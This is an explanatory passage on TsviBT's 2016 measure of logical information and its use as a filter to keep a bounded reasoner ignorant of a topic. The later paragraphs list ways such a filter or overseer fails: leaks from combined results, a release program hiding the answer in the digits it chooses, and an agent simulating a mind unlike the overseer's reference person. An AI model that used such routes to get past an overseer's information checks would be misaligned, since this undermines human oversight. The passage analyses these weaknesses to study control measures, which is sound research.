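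An agent that can't rely on itself to ignore a fact might try not to learn it. For that, it needs to know which other computations would give the fact away. TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, proposes a measure for this. Take a program P that assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations, and a list K of the outputs it has already received. If computation X in fact outputs x, the logical information that X gives about another computation Y is the difference between

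P(Y | K) and P(Y | K together with X = x).

One can measure the difference by how much the uncertainty about Y falls, or by how much the probability of the correct output rises. If nobody has run X yet, one can average the change over X's possible outputs.

This measure can differ from the standard one. Let X and Y be unrelated, difficult computations that each output 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 if their outputs differ and 0 if they agree. P initially gives every output a probability of 0.5. In standard information theory, learning Y reveals nothing about Z, because X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But once a reasoner with limited time knows Y, it can spend all its time on guessing X, and might reach a probability of 0.8 for the true value of Z. Its uncertainty about Z falls from 1 bit to about 0.72, so learning Y has given it about 0.28 bits of logical information.

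The difference affects the value of a computation. The earlier bet wins 10 if the sum of two remote digits is even and loses 10 if it is odd. Computing one digit was worth nothing by itself, provided the agent's credence about the other digit stayed at one half. If knowing the first digit freed enough time for the agent to move its credence in an even sum to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, it would accept the bet at 0.8 and refuse it at 0.2. Computing the first digit would then be worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), or 3.

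### Keeping a reasoner ignorant of a topic

TsviBT considers using this measure as a filter. Someone who wants a reasoner to stay ignorant of X would add to K only results that are useful for other purposes and give no information about X. If P's credences about X stay spread out, one might hope that no reasoner with similar limits could model X well. The filter could, for instance, let an agent learn about everything else without working out a predictor's guess.

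Results that are harmless individually can be revealing when combined. In the example above, Y and Z each provide no information about X by the standard measure, but together they determine it. The filter would therefore have to check every new result against everything the reasoner has already received.

TsviBT doesn't think the proposal works and gives several reasons to doubt its measure. The measure detects a connection to X only while P doesn't know X. If P is powerful enough to compute X by itself, no result changes its credences about X, so every result looks harmless. Using a weak P doesn't solve this, because P needs more time to consider everything in K as K grows, and eventually it has enough time to compute X without K.

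The reasoner may also learn about X from outside the list, for example by observing nearby computers that are working on X. A program that selects which results to release could also compute X privately and pick results whose digits spell out the answer. To stay ignorant, the reasoner would have to learn each result while ignoring the fact that the program selected it, which a good reasoner probably shouldn't do. With logical inductors, nobody could list all the results to withhold, because the traders approach the digits of pi by so many routes, some of them disguised.

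Checking for forbidden information can also cause the harm the check is meant to prevent. TsviBT discusses an overseer that blocks any computation that gives too much information about a simulated person, so that an agent never creates a suffering mind while it thinks. To judge a computation, the overseer has to predict what it would reveal, and a sufficiently detailed prediction may itself simulate the suffering. The overseer also blocks only computations that are clearly informative about the person it uses for comparison, so an agent could still simulate a mind quite unlike that person's.
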